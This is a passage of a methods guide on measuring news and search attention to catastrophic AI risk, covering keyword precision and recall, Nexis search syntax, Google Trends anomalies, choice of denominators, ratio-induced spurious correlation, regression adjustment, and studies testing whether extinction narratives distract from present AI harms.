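| Year | Articles truly about catastrophe | Recall | Precision | Articles returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
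| 1 | 1,000 | 80% | 80% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 80% | 64% | 1,250 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 80% | 40% | 2,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 80% | 20% | 4,000 |

The count quadruples even though the number of articles about catastrophe doesn't change. Dividing by the total number of AI articles would not help if that total stayed the same, because the share would also quadruple.

Multiplying each year's count by that year's precision corrects the series and gives 800 correct articles every year. Multiplying every count by the average precision for the whole period would leave the same proportional growth. The analyst therefore needs a separate sample for each year, and larger samples for the years with low precision. After reading 100 of the 4,000 articles from year 4, the analyst could say only that the number of correct ones was probably between about 500 and 1,100.

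A sample from the latest period alone can still limit how much of the growth could come from falling precision. Precision cannot have started above 100%, so if recall is steady, falling precision can inflate growth by a factor of at most 1 ÷ p₁. The share of *Wall Street Journal* articles that matched Shen's search for AI risk rose about 25-fold between 2016 and 2025. If the 46% precision in the articles that Shen read roughly holds for 2025, falling precision can explain a factor of at most 2.2, and the real rise was at least 11-fold. This limit is rough because those articles were not a random sample, but the rise is too large for changing meanings to explain most of it.

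Falling recall can make a keyword count fall while the number of relevant items rises. Suppose that number rises from 1,000 to 1,500, but recall drops from 80% to 40% because an institute has changed its name and writers have adopted new words. If precision stays at 80%, the count falls from 1,000 to 750.

### Narrow and broad terms

An analyst can avoid many of the unwanted meanings by searching for narrower phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" or "superintelligence", but these miss a lot of relevant text. The Center for AI Safety's statement, probably the best-known warning of its kind, refers to "the risk of extinction from AI" and contains none of the three phrases. A search for them would miss an article that quoted the statement without adding one of them, while a search for "AI safety" would find it through the organization's name. An exact search for "existential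 risk" would also miss a June 2023 headline in *The Times*, quoted by Nerlich, that has "'existential' AI risk". A proximity search for "existential" within three words of "risk" would find it.

Narrow phrases also match articles that aren't about AI risk. "Human extinction" appears in articles about asteroids and climate change. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk works on nuclear war, climate change and biotechnology as well as AI, and the press mentions it in connection with all four. "Superintelligence" mostly meant a hypothetical machine until companies began using it as a brand. Since Meta named a division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, the word has also appeared in articles about hiring and pay. "Alignment" is an even less reliable search term. It names the research field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but it is also used of car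 tyres, the only sense Nerlich had known.

The difference between the two approaches is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose 10,000 articles mention AI and 500 of them are about catastrophic risk:

| | Narrow string | Broad string |
|---|---|---|
| Articles returned | 220 | 1,600 |
| Correct articles | 200 | 400 |
| Precision | 91% | 25% |
| Recall | 40% | 80% |
| F1 score | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Most that falling precision can have inflated growth | 1.1-fold | 4-fold |

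The narrow string finds fewer than half of the relevant articles, so it is a poor measure of volume. It is better for trends, because falling precision can explain very little of its growth. But it is more sensitive to changes in vocabulary, and a single sample cannot bound that error because recall in the earlier period could have been higher or lower.

A compromise is to require both a broad phrase and a term related to catastrophe in the same article, for example ("AI safety" OR "AI risk") AND (extinction OR "loss of control" OR bioweapon). This drops most articles about biased lending or hate speech but keeps articles that quote the 2023 statement and name its publisher. It also keeps articles that discuss a chatbot maker's filters and mention extinction only in passing. Excluding these requires a human reader or a classifier.

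### A missing pair of brackets

Nerlich searched Nexis, a news database, for 'existential risk' AND AI OR 'artificial intelligence'. She found over 2,000 articles in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers. The search string has no brackets, so the results depend on whether the database processes AND or OR first.

Many search systems process AND before OR, and others work from left to right. Either kind would interpret the string as ('existential risk' AND AI) OR 'artificial intelligence' and return every article containing "artificial intelligence", whether or not it mentions a risk. But Nexis processes OR first, according to LexisNexis' *How are Multiple Connectors Processed?*, so it should have searched for 'existential risk' AND (AI OR 'artificial intelligence'), which is presumably what Nerlich wanted.

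The number of results supports this. Ryazanov and colleagues found 5,846 articles about AI on 18 news sites in one year, so 2,000 articles from 18 years of English-language news cannot be all the coverage of AI. The search probably handled the brackets correctly, but the count still includes articles in which the two terms appear far apart and are unrelated.

Processing OR first can also make a search too narrow. Someone who enters AI AND extinction OR superintelligence AND risk may want articles with either pair of words. Nexis would require "AI", "risk" and at least one of the other two, so it would miss an article on AI and extinction that never uses "risk". Brackets prevent both errors because the database processes the terms inside them first, as LexisNexis' *Parentheses to group terms in searches* explains. A published string should always include them, since readers may want to repeat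 the count in another database.

### The unexplained rise in searches in summer 2025

None of these tests works on search indices, because they contain no texts. An analyst also cannot be sure that every search for "AI risk" came from a person.

In Google Trends, interest in both "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on June 5, 2025, stayed high until August 1 and fell back the next day to its earlier trend of steady growth. The cause is unknown. The European Commission opened a consultation on its rules for high-risk AI systems on June 6, a day after the jump, and closed it six weeks later, about two weeks before the drop. The renaming of the American institute on June 3 was in the news for only a few days, while the increased interest lasted eight weeks. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on August 2, but interest in a deadline normally builds gradually and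 does not disappear on the day itself.

The abrupt start and end look more like a change in the data than a change in public interest, which usually peaks after an event and then fades. Random noise in the index would not keep two phrases high for 58 days in a row, but a change in Google's methods might. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) warns that algorithm updates can alter the size of the numbers without any meaningful change in what people search for.

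Automated searches are another possibility. Google filters out most of them, including those made by its own AI search features, but acknowledges that some remain in very rare cases. It sometimes leaves them in deliberately so that the people responsible do not learn they were detected. Google does not disclose how often this happens or how much it changes the index, and there is no direct evidence that it happened in June 2025.

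Other records show that disguised automated traffic can be large. In May and June 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation saw unusually high readership of Wikipedia, much of it apparently from Brazil. After improving its detection, the foundation attributed a large part of the increase to bots imitating human readers, according to heise online's *Wikipedia*. In September, Google withdrew a setting that let users request more results on one page, which disrupted programs that collect search results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Impressions Drop Impact With Google Blocking Bots* (2025) cites an analysis of about 320 sites, 87.7% of which then had fewer appearances in search results, as counted by Google. Those figures come from Google's service for website owners, not from Google Trends, and the timing does not match the drop in August.

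An analyst can narrow down the cause by requesting the same weeks for comparison phrases, such as "AI ethics" or "fire risk". If unrelated phrases also jump on June 5 and drop on August 2, the problem is in the index. If only AI phrases do, a breakdown by country may show whether the extra searches came from one place. Wikipedia page views are a weak cross-check for this period because of the bots. If they are used, it is safer to take the corrected figures and check the split between phones and computers. The Pew Research Center (2026) excludes pages that get less than 5% or more than 95% of their views from mobile devices, which is a sign of automated traffic.

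The anomaly is big enough to affect comparisons of annual averages. If searches doubled during those 58 days, the average for 2025 would be 16% too high, and growth from 2025 to 2026 would look smaller than it was. A group that launched a campaign in the first week of June 2025 would have seen searches for "AI risk" rise sharply and could reasonably have attributed the increase to its campaign.

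## Dividing by total AI coverage

The simplest way to remove general interest in AI from a count of articles about catastrophic AI risk is to divide the count by the total number of AI articles. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles that mention AI in one year and 6,000 a few years later, while its articles about catastrophic AI risk rise from 50 to 180. The number of risk articles has grown 3.6-fold, but their share of AI coverage has fallen from 5% to 3%.

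Both figures are correct, and they correspond to the two kinds of reader that Ryazanov and colleagues distinguish. Someone who read 100 of the newspaper's AI articles a year would have found five about catastrophe in the earlier year and three in the later one. If the newspaper publishes 100,000 articles a year, someone who read ten a day on any subject would have found about two on catastrophic risk in the earlier year and six or seven in the later one.

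The share measures how prominent catastrophe is in press coverage of AI, not how often the public encounters the idea. It fell because only 130 of the 5,000 additional AI articles (2.6%) were about catastrophe. It can keep falling for years even if the number of articles about catastrophe rises every year.

### Choosing the denominator

"Total AI coverage" can be defined in several ways, and the definition chosen can change the direction of the trend as well as its size. The table extends the invented case, on the assumption that every article about catastrophic risk is mainly about AI and also counts as coverage of AI harms.

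| Denominator | Earlier total | Later total | Catastrophic-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All news | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.05% → 0.18% |
| All articles that mention AI | 1,000 | 6,000 | 5% → 3% |
| Articles mainly about AI | 400 | 1,500 | 12.5% → 12% |
| Articles about AI harms | 250 | 600 | 20% → 30% |

The same 50 and 180 articles produce a steep rise, a fall, almost no change and a moderate rise.

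Dividing by all news corrects for changes in the size of the newspaper or archive, but the result still reflects general attention to AI, as in Shen's percentages for *The Wall Street Journal* and the Google Trends index. It suits an analyst who wants to know how often an ordinary reader comes across the subject.

The number of articles that mention AI is the easiest total to obtain, since a keyword search returns it. But it includes passing mentions, which become more common as AI becomes ordinary. A review of a phone with an AI camera counts toward the denominator, though it would be very unlikely to discuss extinction. In the table, articles with only a passing mention rise from 600 to 4,500, which explains most of the fall in the share.

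Counting only articles mainly about AI avoids this, but someone has to identify them by reading or train a program to do so. The analyst must also apply the same restriction to the numerator. An article about nuclear war that names AI as one of several dangers may belong in a count of catastrophic risk, but the analyst has to exclude it from the numerator if it isn't in the denominator.

Articles about AI harms are the right denominator for testing the claim that talk of extinction crowds out other dangers. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses a total of this type to compare themes such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. Shares of this total don't show whether the press is writing more about harm overall. If deepfake scandals doubled the number of articles about harm, the catastrophic share would halve even if the number of articles about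 catastrophe stayed the same.

The numerator and denominator must also count the same unit. The OECD's monitor counts events, so a warning that 300 newspapers report may count once, just like a minor incident that only a few cover. Dividing articles about catastrophe by AI events would give a figure that depends on how many newspapers repeat each story.

### How much the choice matters in two studies

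Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) report in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* that 7.24% of news articles describing negative impacts of AI mention existential risks. They used 41 keywords to search GDELT, a database of world news, for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. After removing unsuitable sites and pages they could not download, they had 42,853 articles from 27 countries. A language model then selected the articles that described any effect of AI, listed the negative effects and assigned each one to a category.

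| Articles in the denominator | Number | Existential share |
|---|---|---|
| All AI articles | 42,853 | 2.8% |
| Articles with any impact of AI, good or bad | 32,439 | 3.6% |
| Articles with a negative impact | 16,312 | 7.2% |

The number of articles on existential risk, about 1,181, is the same in every row. The 2.8% is correct only if the filter missed none of them. One of the researchers labelled 300 articles to test the filter, and its recall was 83%, averaged over articles with and without an impact. If the filter also found only 83% of the articles on existential risk, their share of all AI articles would be 3.3%.

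The 42,853 articles are not all about AI either. The keywords include "Virtual Reality" and "Weapons System", so a report on a missile purchase could be counted. If a fifth of the articles had nothing to do with AI, the existential share of the remainder would be 3.4%. These corrections are small compared with the gap between 2.8% and 7.2%.

The existential share can also be measured by counting impacts instead of articles. The language model found 47,731 negative impacts, almost three per article. Two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 1,060 and placed 38 (3.6%) in the existential category. An article that lists fraud, job losses and extinction counts fully toward the share of articles, but only one of its three impacts is existential.

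A second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), used 31,252 articles from six countries. Of these, 12,385 (40%) described negative impacts, close to the 38% in the larger study. Where 40% applies, a share of the articles describing negative impacts can be converted to a share of all AI articles by multiplying it by 0.4. The agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because both used GDELT for the same period and their countries overlap.

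That conversion may not hold for every group of outlets. In the larger study, existential risks appeared in 9.1% of the negative-impact articles from right-biased outlets and 6.8% of those from left-biased ones. If, for example, negative-impact articles made up 35% of AI articles in right-biased outlets and 50% in left-biased ones, existential risks would appear in 3.2% of all AI articles on the right and 3.4% on the left, reversing the order. Ranking countries or newspapers therefore requires the total AI coverage for each one.

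Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, show how many articles mention AI only in passing. They searched a Swedish newspaper archive for opinion pieces published between January 2000 and October 2023 that contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in Swedish or English. They found 318 articles, read each one, and kept only the 74 that were really about AI. One discarded article argued for linking military and civilian research and named AI as one example of a relevant field.

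Three researchers divided the 74 articles among themselves and labelled 11 as about long-term risk, 31 as about short-term risk and 32 as not about risk. An article counted as being about risk only if risk was part of its main argument. "Short-term" meant a concrete, current problem, and "long-term" meant hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence. These labels only roughly separate catastrophe from other harms, since a warning that today's models could help terrorists make a biological weapon might count as short-term.

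With the figures from both projects side by side, the choice of denominator decides whether their results look similar:

| Denominator | Allaham and colleagues: existential risk, news in 27 countries | Bruinsma and colleagues: long-term risk, Swedish opinion pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the AI search returned | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Articles mainly about AI | not counted | 15% |
| Articles about risks or harms | 7.2% | 26% |

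The 3.5% assumes that none of the discarded Swedish articles was about long-term risk. Catastrophe makes up almost the same share of everything that mentions AI in both bodies of text, but its share of articles about harm is 3.6 times as high in the Swedish one. Part of that difference probably comes from the studies' rules. The news study counted an existential threat if it was one of the impacts in an article, while the Swedish study required it to be part of the main argument. The stricter Swedish rule removed many articles about harm from the denominator as well as the numerator.

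Bruinsma and colleagues found a marked increase in opinion pieces about AI after ChatGPT's release. Those about short-term risk increased most, and those about long-term risk rose more modestly. This counts against the idea that ChatGPT mainly set off a debate about extinction, at least in Swedish opinion pages. But these are increases in the number of articles, and long-term risk could still have grown faster in percentage terms. For example, if 10 of the 31 short-term articles and 2 of the 11 long-term ones had appeared before the release, long-term risk's share of risk articles would have risen from 17% to 30%.

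The numbers are also small enough for a single author to affect the result. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on long-term risk, and without those four, the long-term share of articles about AI would be 10% instead of 15%.

### When division removes general AI attention

Dividing by AI coverage removes the effect of general AI attention only if articles about catastrophe would grow in proportion to AI coverage when interest in catastrophe stays the same. In the invented case, AI coverage grew sixfold, so proportional growth would have raised the number of articles about catastrophe from 50 to 300. The newspaper published 180, so the share fell.

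Coverage may not grow that way. Suppose 40 articles a year come from sources that do not depend on how much the newspaper writes about AI, such as book reviews, scientists' warnings and a columnist with a long-standing interest. Suppose also that 1% of all AI articles discuss catastrophe:

risk articles = 40 + 0.01 × AI articles

This gives 50 risk articles when there are 1,000 about AI, and 100 when there are 6,000. The share would fall from 5% to 1.7% with no change in interest in catastrophe. The 180 risk articles that actually appeared are 80 more than expected by this standard, which would mean interest has risen, but 120 fewer than expected by the proportional standard, which would mean it has fallen.

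The share can also mislead in the opposite direction, rising with general attention to AI even if nobody has become more worried. For example, a newspaper with one technology reporter may cover only products, then start to write about long-range dangers once AI is important enough for a team of five.

Some evidence suggests that proportional growth is a reasonable starting point. Articles that mentioned AGI kept pace with AI coverage in Ryazanov and colleagues' data, and so did incidents in the OECD's data, though most incidents are not catastrophes. As a rough check, an analyst can take a period without major news about catastrophic risk and compare the topic's share of AI coverage in months with much AI coverage and months with little. If the share is clearly lower in the busy months, dividing by total AI coverage corrects too much.

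The share is also unstable when total AI coverage is small. If a newspaper published 20 AI articles in one month of 2012, one article about a robot uprising would put the catastrophic share at 5%, and a second would double it. Combining several months or a whole year gives a steadier figure for the period before AI became a regular subject.

### Correlations that division creates

Two unrelated series can become correlated when an analyst divides both by the same total. The statistician Karl Pearson described this problem in 1897 and called it "spurious correlation". *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics*, an early textbook, gives an example. If someone measures three bones from human skeletons and groups the measurements at random, the measurements will be uncorrelated. But if they divide two of the measurements in each group by the third, the two ratios will probably have a correlation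 approaching 0.5, because both ratios tend to be small when the third bone is large.

For series x and y divided by a common total z, with all three unrelated, the correlation is approximately

r ≈ v_z² ÷ √[(v_x² + v_z²) × (v_y² + v_z²)]

where v is each series' standard deviation divided by its mean, a measure of how much it varies relative to its size. If all three vary equally, r is 0.5. The more the total varies, the closer r comes to 1. A simulation in R-bloggers' *The real meaning of spurious correlations* used 500 random values of each series. With a variation of 10% in all three, the correlation between the ratios was 0.45. When the variation in the divisor doubled to 20%, it rose to 0.84.

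AI coverage varies a great deal from month to month, so the effect can be strong. Suppose the monthly numbers of articles about extinction and about AI and copyright each vary by 20%, and total AI coverage varies by 40%, all independently. The two topics' shares of AI coverage would have a correlation of about 0.8. An analyst might conclude that copyright disputes and fears of extinction are related, although the correlation comes entirely from dividing both by the same total.

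The formula assumes that the counts do not depend on the total, which is rarely true of AI coverage. If both counts instead rise and fall in proportion to the total, the misleading correlation is in the raw counts, because general AI attention drives both, and division removes it. Most real series probably fall between these two cases, so neither the correlation of the counts nor that of the shares is safe to interpret alone.

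Comparing a share with its own denominator is even worse. If the number of articles about catastrophe stays at 50 a month, their share of AI coverage falls whenever total AI coverage grows. A chart of the share and the total would make it look as if enthusiasm for AI drives out concern about catastrophe.

The same difficulty affects regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once. *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited* (Kronmal, 1993) found that regressions using a ratio as the outcome or as one of the factors can lead to wrong conclusions, and recommended against using ratios in regression at all. Dividing only the outcome can mislead an analyst. Suppose a major product launch raises AI coverage from 1,000 to 2,000 articles in a month, while the number about catastrophe stays at 50. The share about catastrophe falls from 5% to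 2.5%, so an analyst who regressed that share on launches could wrongly conclude that each launch halves attention to catastrophe.

Kronmal's advice concerns regression and is no reason to stop publishing shares. If 3% of a newspaper's AI articles discuss catastrophe, that figure is an accurate description whatever caused the articles. Problems arise when someone uses the figure to explain something else or looks for its causes.

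### Shares that sum to one

If every AI article belongs to exactly one category, the shares of all categories sum to 100%. One share can then rise only if at least one other falls. This is a problem for the measurement of catastrophic risk, because companies keep releasing products and the press keeps writing about them:

| Subject | Articles, year 1 | Share | Articles, year 2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
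| Catastrophic risk | 50 | 5% | 50 | 2.5% |
| Other harms | 150 | 15% | 150 | 7.5% |
| Products and business | 800 | 80% | 1,800 | 90% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | 2,000 | 100% |

Catastrophic risk's share of AI coverage has halved, but the newspaper published just as many articles about it. The share would also have halved if AI coverage had stayed at 1,000 articles and editors had cut the number about catastrophe to 25, so someone who saw only the shares could not tell the two cases apart.

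The constraint also makes negative correlations between shares almost inevitable. With two categories, the correlation is exactly −1. With k categories whose shares vary equally, the average correlation between pairs is −1 ÷ (k − 1), or about −0.33 for four categories. So if the share of articles about bias falls as the share about extinction rises, that doesn't show that coverage of extinction crowded out coverage of bias. A study would need to show that the number of articles about bias fell, or rose less than it otherwise would have.

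A partial remedy is to compare two categories directly and leave out the rest. In both years, the table has one article about catastrophe for every three about other harms, and the increase in product news does not affect that ratio. Statisticians usually take the ratio's logarithm, so that a doubling and a halving are changes of equal size in opposite directions. The ratio still depends on both categories, so a wave of deepfake scandals would lower it even if coverage of catastrophe did not change, just as a wave of product launches lowered the share.

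Shares can add up to more than 100% when an article can belong to several categories. In Allaham and colleagues' global study, the shares of the six categories they analysed add up to 115%, because an article about AI in elections, for example, may mention fraud, privacy and extinction. The existential share could therefore rise without any other harm's share falling. But articles that do not mention existential risk still lower its share, because they count towards the total.

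### Dividing one Google Trends series by another

Search data offer no count of all AI searches, so analysts sometimes divide the index for a risk term by the index for "AI". This works in principle if both terms are in the same request. Google divides each by all searches and scales both by the same peak, so these factors cancel. As *Aggregating Google Trends* (2017) sets out, the ratio of the two index values equals the ratio of the true search figures, apart from rounding:

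index for risk term ÷ index for "AI" = searches for risk term ÷ searches for "AI"

If the analyst downloads the terms separately, each series has its own peak of 100. The ratio can still show relative change over time, because the scaling factor is constant within each series, but it can't show the level, so a value of 1 would not mean that people search for extinction as often as for AI.

The ratio is a true share only if the denominator includes every search in the numerator. Google Trends counts searches that contain a term alongside other words, so the total for "AI" includes searches for "AI extinction". Most searches for "superintelligence" don't contain "AI", so dividing them by searches for "AI" compares two largely separate groups. The denominator also excludes searches that name only a product, such as "ChatGPT" or "Claude". If users who once searched for "AI" now search for products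 by name, the denominator shrinks and the ratio rises, even if interest in catastrophic risk has not grown.

**Rounding** does the most damage, because "AI" is vastly more popular than any phrase about catastrophe. West (2020), in *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series*, works out the limits. An index value m stands for a true value between m − ½ and m + ½, except that the peak of 100 is exact. The true ratio of x to y therefore lies between

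(x − ½) ÷ (y + ½) and (x + ½) ÷ (y − ½)

Suppose "AI" is at 100 one year and 80 the next, while the risk term goes from 1 to 2. The ratio seems to rise 2.5-fold, from 1% to 2.5%. But these values are rounded to whole numbers, so the true ratio was between 0.5% and 1.5% in the first year and between 1.9% and 3.1% in the second. The real increase could be anywhere from 1.2-fold to 6.3-fold.

West solves this by connecting the two terms through others of intermediate popularity. Suppose the risk term peaks at 30 in a request where a somewhat more popular term peaks at 100. In the next request, that second term peaks at 30 and a still more popular one at 100, and so on until the fourth request reaches "AI". Multiplying the ratios gives 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, so the risk term's peak is 0.81% of the peak for "AI", with a range from 0.76% to 0.87% because of rounding. A single request comparing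 the two terms directly would show the risk term at 1, which leaves a range from 0.5% to 1.5%.

West's free program builds such a ladder of terms in advance, chooses the chain of requests with the tightest limits, and then finds where any new term belongs on the ladder. In a test with 200 Bavarian towns, it needed an average of two requests per town. It could put Munich, at about 2% of the search interest in "facebook", on the same scale as the small town of Arnstorf, at about 0.003%. *Can online attention signals help fact-checkers fact-check?* (2021) used the program to compare search interest in different claims. For recent years, Google's trial API may make the ladder unnecessary, but Google has not opened it to everyone, and the ordinary website still compares at most eight terms at a time.

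Solving the rounding problem still leaves sampling noise, which is worst for rare terms. If a week's sample contains 25 searches for the risk term and 10,000 for "AI", chance typically shifts the first number by about 20% and the second by about 1%. The ratio is then uncertain by about 20%, almost the same as the risk term's count, so dividing by "AI" does not reduce sampling noise.

Averaging several downloads reduces sampling error. *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models* (2021) found that averages of seven separate samples for the search "GDP Growth" agreed with each other much better than single samples did. Averaging seven independent samples reduces an uncertainty of 20% to about 8%. The downloads must come from different days, because Google stores each result and returns the same numbers for 24 hours.

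Changes in Google's methods may or may not cancel out when a risk term is divided by "AI". *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* cites research showing that a new sampling strategy in January 2022 produced higher values. If it raised the values for a risk term and "AI" by the same factor, the ratio is unaffected. But at the start of 2024, the number of zeros in the paper's data on flu-related searches rose by 40%. A change of this kind affects rare terms but not popular ones, so the ratio of a risk term to "AI" could have fallen in early 2024 for that reason alone.

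### Comparing with terms outside AI

Another option is to divide by a term unrelated to AI. Harlan Stewart of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, did this in *How popular is ChatGPT?* (2023), three months after ChatGPT's release. Stewart compares the method to placing a familiar object in a product photo to show scale. Since ChatGPT's release, Americans had searched for it more often than for Taylor Swift, but only about a third as often as for the word game Wordle. Worldwide, interest in AI had been similar to interest in dinosaurs for most of a decade, then roughly tripled in less than a year and matched interest in birds.

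Searches about AI alignment were far less common. Over ten years they rose from the level of "digital scent technology" to the level of "colonization of the moon", roughly quadrupling in the last two years. Stewart could not tell from the graph whether ChatGPT had affected them, and did no statistical analysis.

Dividing alignment searches by searches for an unrelated topic with steady interest, such as dinosaurs, gives a proxy for the volume of interest in alignment, while dividing them by AI searches gives a proxy for alignment's share of interest in AI. The two measures differ a lot on Stewart's rough figures. If interest in AI was flat before it tripled, a quadrupling of alignment searches is an increase of only about a third relative to AI, and general AI attention would account for about four fifths of the growth in alignment searches on a log scale. These figures are estimates read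 from a graph, so they can't support a firmer conclusion.

The reference term needs a stable search volume and about the same popularity as the term being measured. Wordle would be a bad choice for a trend because searches for it had fallen by two thirds since spring 2022. Google suggests comparing with foods, celebrities or the weather, but searches for celebrities jump with scandals and album releases, and searches for the weather vary by season. A very popular reference also brings back the rounding problem, so "alignment" is better compared with "moon colonies" than with "Taylor Swift". The method in *Aggregating Google Trends* takes the median of several comparisons, so one reference term with an unusual year has little influence.

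### Which figures to report together

A share should never appear without the two counts behind it. For news and social media, an analyst should give these figures for every period:

- the number of items about catastrophic risk
- the number of items about AI, with the search string and a statement of whether passing mentions count
- the first number divided by the second
- the total number of items in the archive, so that readers can see whether the archive itself grew

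The share of articles about AI harms should be reported alongside these measures only when the claim is about catastrophe and other dangers competing for coverage. It also needs a separate total as its denominator.

Search data has no counts, so the closest equivalent is a pair of ratios. One divides search interest in the risk term by interest in "AI", and the other divides it by the median interest in several steady terms unrelated to AI. Both ratios should be reported with the range of values that rounding allows and the number of downloads averaged.

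For the newspaper with 50 and then 180 articles, "coverage of catastrophic AI risk more than tripled" and "catastrophic risk is a shrinking part of the AI debate" are both true, but either would mislead on its own. A fair summary would be "Articles about catastrophic AI risk rose from 50 to 180, while articles mentioning AI rose from 1,000 to 6,000, so the share fell from 5% to 3%."

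## Adjusting for general AI attention in a statistical model

Dividing by AI coverage assumes that articles about catastrophic risk grow in proportion to it. A regression estimates the relationship from the data instead. The analyst fits a line that predicts the number of risk articles from the amount of AI coverage, then looks for months in which the actual number was well above or below the prediction. With R for risk articles and A for AI articles in month t, the usual form is

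ln(R_t) = a + b × ln(A_t) + e_t

The coefficient b is roughly the percentage by which risk articles rise when AI coverage rises by 1%. The residual e is the part that AI coverage does not explain. A residual of 0.2 means about 22% more risk articles than predicted. If b is exactly 1, ln(A_t) can move to the left-hand side:

ln(R_t ÷ A_t) = a + e_t

The left-hand side is now the logarithm of the share, so division is the special case in which the coefficient is one. Other values can change the verdict. In the earlier example, a newspaper's AI articles rose from 1,000 to 6,000 and its risk articles from 50 to 180:

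| Coefficient b | Risk coverage, as AI coverage grows | Expected risk articles | The actual 180 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | does not change | 50 | 260% more |
| 0.5 | grows more slowly | 122 | 47% more |
| 1 | grows in proportion | 300 | 40% fewer |
| 1.2 | grows faster | 429 | 58% fewer |

At a coefficient of about 0.71, 180 articles is exactly the expected number.

The analyst should estimate b using data from the months before the event or campaign under study. A regression fitted to the whole period forces the residuals to average zero, and it attributes to AI coverage the effects of anything else that grew alongside it. Suppose a campaign gradually doubled catastrophe's share of AI coverage while that coverage grew sixfold. The regression would give a coefficient of about 1.4 and show no unusual months, so the analyst would miss the campaign's effect.

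Months with no risk articles are a problem because zero has no logarithm. Poisson regression, a method for counts, avoids this by modelling the expected number of risk articles as exp(a + b × ln(A_t)). It does not help with zeros in Google Trends, which are missing values.

### Grunewald's test of the distraction claim

*Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023) used this kind of adjustment to test whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Grunewald works in AI governance and says he is closer to the people who focus on existential risk than to their critics. He used Google search data from January 2022 onward for 14 topics: four subjects such as algorithmic bias, five advocates who concentrate on present harms, and five organizations.

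He assumes that general interest in AI affects both interest in existential risk and interest in each of the 14 topics. Interest in existential risk may then have its own effect on each topic. All other influences are assumed to be independent of one another. In linear form, the model is

interest in topic = a + β × interest in existential risk + γ × interest in AI + e

Each series is measured in standard deviations, so β is how many standard deviations a topic's series changes when interest in existential risk rises by one standard deviation and interest in AI stays the same.

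These are six of the 14 results. The last column compares searches after the spring 2023 wave of news about existential risk with searches between ChatGPT's launch and that wave.

| Topic | Estimated effect (β) | 95% interval | Change after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to 0.30 | −0.5 |
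| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily M. Bender, a linguist and critic of AI companies | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |

The effects are modest. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations would move a topic from its typical level of interest to a level it exceeds 38% of the time. The intervals for the eight topics not shown all include zero.

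Grunewald concludes that existential risk has not reduced interest in present harms, with copyright as a possible exception. He considers the copyright result fairly uninformative, because people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. But the interval for AI ethics is also entirely below zero. Copyright and AI ethics are the only two of the four subjects (as opposed to people and organizations) with clear estimates, and both estimates are negative. Searches for both subjects still rose strongly after spring 2023, so any distraction was smaller than whatever else was raising interest in them.

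As a check, Grunewald ran the model on well-known advocates of AI safety, for whom interest in existential risk ought to increase searches. The estimates were 0.3 for Stuart Russell, 0.2 for Max Tegmark, 0.1 for both Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and −0.1 for Paul Christiano, who is less famous. These results support the model only weakly, although Grunewald counts them in its favor. Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that spring that AI development should be shut down, yet his estimate is a quarter of Bender's. If the model barely detects an effect that almost certainly exists, its failure to find one for most present harms is little evidence that none exists.

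Grunewald writes that the causal model is not accurate, that it probably omits other common causes, and that the result is weak evidence. Searches are one of five kinds of evidence in his post. He also found that critics focused on present harms gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring, and that the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million in August 2023. Commenters on the post mostly argued about the critics' motives. None disputed the statistics, and one reported reaching the same conclusion in a separate investigation.

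### Testing the same claim by experiment

An experiment that randomly assigns who reads about extinction can avoid this adjustment, because the readers and the comparison group have the same interest in AI on average. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the three online experiments described earlier. In each, participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines differed in subject but not in tone.

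The first study had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely the harms were and how large their impact would be. The extinction headlines changed the ratings as follows:

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
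| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction headlines distracted people, the estimates in the last three rows should be negative. Five of the six are positive, though only the +0.18 is statistically significant after the P-values are adjusted. The one negative estimate, −0.42, just missed significance after adjustment (P = 0.051), and the larger third study did not reproduce it.

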